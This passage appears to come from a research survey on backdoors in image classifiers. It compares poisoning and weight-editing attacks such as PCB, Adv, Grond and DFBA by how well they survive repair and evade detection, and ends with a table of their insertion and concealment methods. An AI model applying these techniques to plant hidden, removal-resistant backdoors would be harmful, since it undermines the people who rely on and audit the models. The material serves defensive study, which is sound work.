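Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest that attackers who poison data are at a disadvantage because they control what the model learns but not which weights store it. So there are probably weights close to the original ones that work equally well without the backdoor, and the repair method searches for them.

Two attacks were designed to test this limit. One changes only the data. It splits the trigger into several parts, puts one part in each poisoned image and later uses several together. This backdoor still succeeded at least 35 percent of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. The other, the Parameter-Controlled Backdoor (PCB), requires control over training and uses gradient descent to store the backdoor in a small random subset of the weights. PCB succeeded at least 75 percent of the time after repair, and its detectability was at most 0.66.

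PCB used the same trigger as Adv, a poisoning attack in the same study. On CIFAR-10, Adv succeeded 98 percent of the time and had a detectability of 0.68, but repair with the same amount of trusted data reduced its success rate to 1 percent. The two backdoors were about equally hard to detect, but only PCB was hard to remove. This suggests that control over the weights can help a backdoor resist removal more than it helps it avoid detection. But PCB also trains on images with the trigger much more often than Adv does, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference.

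The table separates three things that can affect how visible a backdoor is: how it enters the weights, what the attacker does to conceal it, and which trigger it uses. The rows for Grond with and without suppression differ only in concealment. No two rows differ only in how the backdoor was inserted, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of gradient descent.

| Attack | Method of insertion | Concealment from defenses | Trigger |
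|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models by Hong and colleagues | Ordinary training on poisoned data | None | Fixed pattern |
| Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch | Ordinary training on poisoned data | Some images with the trigger keep their correct labels | Picture or patches, weaker during training |
| Adv | Ordinary training on poisoned data | Labels stay unchanged | Adversarial pattern |
| Grond without suppression | Ordinary training on poisoned data | Labels stay unchanged | Faint pattern computed on a clean model |
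| Grond | Training on poisoned data, with resets after each epoch | Labels stay unchanged, and the resets suppress prominent channels | Faint pattern computed on a clean model |
| PCB | Training that stores the backdoor in selected weights | The choice of weights makes repair harder | Same as Adv |
| Handcrafted models by Hong and colleagues | Direct edits | Limits on weight size, lowered biases and, in some models, filters that survive pruning | Fixed pattern, or one optimized for the network |
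| DFBA, basic version | Direct edits | The path stays silent on clean images | Pattern computed from the edited weights |
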